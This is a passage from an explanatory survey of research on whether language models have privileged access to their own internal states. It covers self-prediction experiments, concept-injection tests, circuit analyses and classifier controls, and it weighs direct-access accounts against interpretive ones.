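A model that misreports its reasons may still have some access to them, just as people who didn't notice that a photograph had been swapped may have known which face they preferred. Researchers have looked for such access by comparing models with outside observers and by changing models' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. The results vary partly because the experiments use very different tasks, such as predicting one's next word and noticing a disturbance in one's activations.

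### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model trained on them. In one example, the model had to give the second letter of what it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". Asking for the whole completion would have been too easy, because the model could just complete the sentence. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

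Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's answers 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent, still below Llama's accuracy about itself.

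The models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If it predicted itself perfectly, it would give "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3.

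In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of grounding, because the model's reports changed along with what they described.

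Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then taking the second letter. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A model can't compute a whole review before writing its first word. If this explanation is right, the model reports on its answer by first answering the original question, much as people do according to outward-looking accounts of self-knowledge. The result supports the view that the model has direct access to a short answer it is ready to give, but it doesn't show that the model observes how it reached that answer.

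The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained models on a question closer to Nisbett and Wilson's, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one percentage point even on the easier questions.

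In a 2025 study separate from their temperature tests, Song and others found no evidence that models have better access to their own linguistic knowledge than an outside observer has. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared models' stated judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

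Song and others also offered a different explanation of the earlier result, which Lindsey summarises. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most closely. Llama may therefore have beaten GPT-4o for the same reason a close relative of Llama would have, so the advantage needn't come from any faculty for self-knowledge. This doesn't make the advantage unreal, since a model that simulates itself would also do well at predicting a near copy.

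### Later tests of self-prediction

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning them. The models had to predict a particular word in their own reply, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which of five questions had led to one of their answers, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, models did better on these tasks when the behaviour was their own than other models did on the same behaviour (p = 0.021).

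This comparison is less demanding than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the observers had never studied the model they were predicting. In the last two tasks, a model could also recognise its own way of writing without access to its internal states. The overall advantage is therefore weak evidence against an interpretive account.

Naphade and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from GPT-5.2. They compared its immediate choice in a dilemma, its choice after written reasoning, and its immediate prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The prediction was closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate choice was, and they conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking a model to predict a considered choice may make it consider the dilemma more fully. They found that such a request spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the dilemma, and they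 suggest that this produces a broader analysis. That would improve the prediction even if the model had no access to its future reasoning.

Two other studies from 2026 found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to judge claims about the other as well as the other learned to judge claims about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in a range of evaluations. When they could read a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

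Claude may have been better at reading such records than some of the models it was judging, but private information about themselves should have helped those models compensate. Both results favour the interpretive account for questions about a model's general tendencies, although *Strangers to Themselves* warns that behaviour on long tasks, where a model sees only the opening situation, may be hard for anyone to predict.

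### Injecting a concept

Observer comparisons depend on finding a fair observer. Concept injection avoids this difficulty, because the text is the same whether or not researchers have changed the activations. An observer who sees only the text can't do better than chance. Lindsey carried out the procedure as follows:

1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The difference is a pattern for the concept of bread.
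2. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.
3. Starting just before the question, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Another model graded the answer. To succeed, the model had to reply coherently, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before it mentioned the concept.

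The last requirement rules out reports that the model could have inferred from its own words after it started talking about bread.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. This favours the hypothesis that self-reports can draw on internal states, since nothing in the text distinguished the two kinds of trial. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. When the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about a concept without claiming an injection, it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

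Most trials failed, however. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its output even though the model did not report it.

Even successful reports contained details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense". He also tried subtracting a concept's pattern instead of adding it. The model detected these injections about as often, but named words with no discernible connection to them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". He suspects it made these answers up.

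Another of his experiments resembles the card swap. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply himself. When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

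The model therefore seems to rely on traces of what it was about to say, as well as the text. People in the card swap may likewise have kept some trace of their choice, but no one could plant a false one. The model's reason for thinking of bread was still a confabulation, so the result favours a mixture of access and interpretation. Lindsey tested Claude models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.1, before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

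### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether one mechanism does both. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Llama peaked at 32 per cent for detection and 13 per cent for naming. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen control trials.

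The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. With "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. We would expect a model with partial access to the content of the injection to guess something related, such as "cake" for "bread".

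Lederman and Mahowald also found that detection and naming depend on different things. In one version, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" in the conversation with the concept word, so that the text contained a clue. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points, and its detection rate by up to 11. In another version, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, and correct naming fell sharply. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and identifies it by other means. When the injection continues during the reply, it also pushes the model towards saying the right word.

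They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal at one stage is followed by confabulation at the next. It also fits Carruthers's account of emotions, in which people have private evidence that they must interpret. The result favours a mixture of private access and interpretation, because the model has information that a reader of the text lacks but has to guess what that information means.

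At many layers, injection made Qwen equally likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought, which suggests a bias towards answering yes to such questions. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies, and it agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the rate for the main question at the same layer, so bias doesn't fully explain the detection figures, but it probably inflates them.

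Singh and colleagues raise a different doubt, about what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated these claims by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as injections, even when they were told to distinguish the two.

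This shows that the models couldn't tell where the disturbance came from, but it doesn't show that they had no access to it, since the prompt in the injection trials gave no sign of a disturbance. Similarly, people who took a dummy pill in Nisbett and Schachter's experiment felt real symptoms but seem to have blamed the wrong cause. The finding about the models therefore favours a mixture of private evidence and interpretation. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outside researchers can't alter those models' activations.

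### The parts that produce the report

Researchers can partly determine what a model detects by finding the components that produce its answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found two groups of features that contributed to the model's answers. Features are activation patterns that respond to a particular kind of input.

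The first group, called gates, makes the model answer "no" by default and is most active when nothing has been injected. The second group, the evidence carriers, appears in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands, each responding to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the main gates to their usual values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' switched-off state into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no real difference.

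A further test is evidence against the idea that injections work only by pushing the model's activations in one "say yes" direction. The test injected the difference between two concepts' patterns, in both orders. Subtracting "justice" from "bread", for example, gives the opposite of subtracting "bread" from "justice", so if only one direction mattered, at most one of the two differences could cause detection. But among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both differences caused detection 23.3 per cent of the time.

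The gates seem to come from training on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training, couldn't distinguish injections from controls after pre-training or after fine-tuning on sample conversations, but began to do so after training on pairs. Macar and colleagues got the same effect when they repeated this step, whatever the subject of the pairs. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it.

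Training against claims of inner states also seems to hide some of the ability. The researchers removed a pattern from Gemma's activations that makes the model refuse requests, and detection rose steeply:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training only | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
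| Assistant with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The 40 per cent result from the version without fine-tuning was meaningless, which shows why controls matter. The researchers also trained a single pattern and added it to every run of the assistant. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training and caused no false alarms. They think it mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already registers.

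These results favour internal access over a reading of the text as the explanation, and show that the access depends on many signals. But naming a concept relied on largely separate, later components, as the findings about apples suggest. The evidence also doesn't establish the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require, because a circuit could work this way without representing the disturbances as its own states.

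In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder one. Their prompts contained ten labelled words, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". They used only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so earlier words in the reply couldn't influence the result. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

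| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The results varied a good deal around the averages. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time. The figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts it located most accurately.

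Within each model, Zou and colleagues traced the model's answer to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at a second position, the model usually named the second. When the researchers reset the gate heads, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location.

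The models' accuracy was below chance with random patterns of the same size as the concepts, so in this experiment the models weren't simply responding to large numbers in their activations, the kind of rule Singh and colleagues had imagined. The result favours direct access, but only to the place where something changed, since nobody asked the models what had changed or how it affected their thinking.

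### Injections earlier in the conversation

In most of these experiments, the injection was still present while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it first. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the scripted first exchange of a conversation, then asked about the injection in a second message. The model could answer correctly only by using activations stored from the first exchange.

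By default, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into the words they favoured. A strong "yes" appeared in the later layers but mostly vanished in the last two or three, so the information was present but something near the output suppressed it.

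The prompt's effect is hard to interpret. The model did about as well when it was falsely told that researchers had retrained it as when it was told the truth. When the question vaguely asked whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text helped more than the explanation did, with accuracy averaging 84 per cent across the two kinds of trial. The explanation can't have worked just by teaching the model where to look. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, though it helped Qwen2.5-72B.

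Control questions provide a partial check for a general bias. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it changed the answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Answers to the question about injection changed by up to 39 points, but in several conditions they changed less than the answers to the misconception questions.

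This study also found more access to content than Lederman and Mahowald did. Given a list of nine concepts, the model's late layers favoured the right one 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits of information, out of the roughly 3.17 (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would yield. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model having recognised it. For example, a leftover tendency to say "death" would lead to the right choice from the list.

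The detection results favour direct access to earlier states, because the injection had ended and the text contained no trace of it. They also show that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks information. The tests used open-weight models from 2024.

### Training models to report their own weights

Injected concepts are unnatural, and a model might be able to notice one without knowing anything about its ordinary decisions. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues studied decisions directly by adapting the research on the weights behind human choices to language models. According to Lindsey, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose according to randomly generated weights, and found that the models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their choices. Further training improved the reports.

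Random weights control for the possibility that a model that reports caring about the size of a flat might be repeating what people usually care about. The model can't use common sense to guess randomly generated weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used this method in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* to study how models develop accurate self-reports. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights for five attributes of a product.

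For example, a character called Gregor Samsa might care much more about a washing machine's noise than about its price. The model learns to choose quiet machines for him, but nobody tells it how much weight he gives each feature. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it to state those weights.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report accurately the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a self-report. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report their weights accurately. In the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, the correlation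 between reports and choices was negative.

Atkinson and colleagues found that the later version of the large model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version. They suggest that the model can report its preferences only if they are available early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a medium-sized model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

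They then measured how much each trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The match between these two patterns, where 1 is an exact match, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones across 32 pairs of models. This suggests that accurate reports partly share a cause with the choices, as grounding requires. But the pairs aren't independent tests, because every accurate reporter started from the same late version of the model and every inaccurate one from the same early version. Other changes between those two versions could explain some of the difference.

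These results favour internal access to what drives a choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson found that people report such influences poorly. They don't show that the model observes its own decisions as it makes them. Singh and colleagues point out that Plunkett's reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. In the later study, the stored knowledge may be about Gregor Samsa instead, since the model was asked for his preferences. The model could use one learned fact about him both to choose and to report, without representing its own decision.

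Training can also teach a model to report an internal signal correctly by relying on another signal that usually accompanies it, a problem researchers call causal bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* addresses this by training models on cases in which researchers alter the signal. The trained models used some of the same components to report ordinary internal signals and to detect anomalies. This links the injection experiments to more natural self-reports, but the paper leaves open whether models have privileged access before such training.

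### Comparing reports with what is available

Some apparent successes on these tests disappear once an observer gets the same input. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to classify new sentences. It did well, which they took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' words alone, with no access to the model's later layers, and it did as well as Llama or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by an arbitrary pattern in the activations that didn't correspond to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer.

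They found the same problem in a study where models judged how strongly they held a belief against contrary evidence, such as a text placing France's capital in Rome. Gemma 3 27B's judgements were right 48 and 42 per cent of the time on two measures, while a classifier given only the key words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57 and 50 per cent. The classifier needed no access to the model's processing, like Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, who never read the applicant's file. Both results favour the view that self-reports come from interpretation.

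Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tried to combine several controls. He altered a component of a model while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked it whether its computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing, and from runs with random alterations that he tried to make equally disruptive. A text-only copy of the model served as the outside observer. The study covered eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

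No model did better than chance. If we pick one altered run and one sham run at random, a model with some access should give the stronger report of a change for the altered run more than half the time. Across 11,216 pairs, the figure was 50.07 per cent, and Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over guessing is less than 0.15 percentage points. This limit on the size of the effect is more informative than a failure to find a significant one.

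However, the activations of two of the models contained information about the alteration, which a simple classifier detected with 96 and 75 per cent accuracy. A model that he had trained to report such changes was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence in that answer after an alteration. Its stated confidence distinguished altered from sham runs 65 per cent of the time. Similarly, pupil widening was a sign that some people had detected a swap they didn't report.

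Ferrara's results favour the interpretive account of what these models say when asked directly. They don't cover larger models, and he matched the disruption caused by the random alterations in only one of the eight. Size alone can't explain the disagreement with other studies, since Zou's models were no larger. Zou and colleagues chose the conditions and concepts that worked best, and asked where the change was rather than whether there was one.

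Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from an activation at the end of the prompt. Early in pre-training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, or 11.1 per cent. By the end, the classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

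The model had therefore learned to report information that had long been easy to find. It did so without the preference training that Macar and colleagues found necessary for yes-or-no detection, probably because choosing among nine sentences doesn't require the model to overcome a tendency to say yes or no. The disturbance was also four times the size of a typical activation. Half the trials used random patterns, and the model must have located at least 79 per cent of those to reach 89.6 per cent overall. Zou's models couldn't do this in their task, so how much a model can detect may depend heavily on the strength and location of the disturbance. When Rubin and colleagues moved the disturbance from the first layer to the seventh, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

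They also tested untrained networks with random weights. The classifier could still identify the disturbed sentence 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list, and 21.5 per cent of the time 256 tokens later. The network's design carries a trace of the disturbance forward even without training. A trained model that reports this trace has access that a reader of its text lacks, but it may need to do little more than pick up a signal that was already there.
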